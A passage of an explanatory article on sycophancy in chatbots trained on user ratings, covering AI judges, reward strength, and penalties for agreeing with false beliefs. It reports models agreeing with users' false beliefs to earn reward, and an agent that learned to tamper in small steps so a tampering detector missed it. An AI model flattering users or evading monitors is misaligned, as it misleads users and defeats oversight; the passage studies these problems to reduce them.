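| Planted errors, stronger model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, weaker model | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, stronger model | 215 | 34% |
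| Real complaints, weaker model | 274 | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so it may not have preferred the faulty answer in all the remaining cases. When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, it chose the correct one more than 96 per cent of the time. It was less accurate when the revisions also differed in other ways, and it tended to favour improvements in style.

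An AI judge may also miss the errors that are hardest for the chatbot to correct. When the stronger revising model acted as the judge, it chose correctly in 87.7 per cent of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in only 72.2 per cent of cases where it had needed feedback. If a developer relies only on a similar model to judge answers, the chatbot will not get information that users could have provided. Even telling the stronger model only that the answer was wrong raised its success rate on planted errors from 86.3 to 89.7 per cent.

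The results for real complaints are less certain, because another model decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the judge's choices, though they expect the problem to persist in training.

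Written complaints are also more informative than a thumbs-up. A developer can check whether a reported error is real and correct it without rewarding the chatbot for making users happy.

### Limiting the effect of the reward

Some developers keep the ratings but limit how far training can change the chatbot to raise them. Shapira and colleagues analyse a standard form of training, in which the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

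(original probability) × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot agrees in 30 per cent of its answers. If agreeing answers have a reward 0.5 higher than the others, the share of agreeing answers rises to 32 per cent when β is 0.2, 41 per cent when β is 1 and 76 per cent when β is 4. Weaker training therefore does less damage, but it still moves the chatbot in the wrong direction. More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that even very weak training increases agreement with a false belief if agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

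One study tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Generating more drafts and picking the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those questions and correction more common on the rest. Limiting the reward's influence therefore also gives up improvements on most questions. In Meta's test, putting less weight on hearts likewise reduced both the unwanted farewells and the gain in hearts.

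A more selective method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In the example above, that penalty is 0.5, which returns the share of agreeing answers to 30 per cent. They haven't trained a chatbot with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose among several drafts.

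To apply the penalty, a developer has to know that the user is wrong and detect when the chatbot agrees. Agreement can be subtle, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that favour the user's view. Training may increase any kind of agreement that the detector misses. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised their apple-collecting agent using a detector trained to recognise tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the detector.
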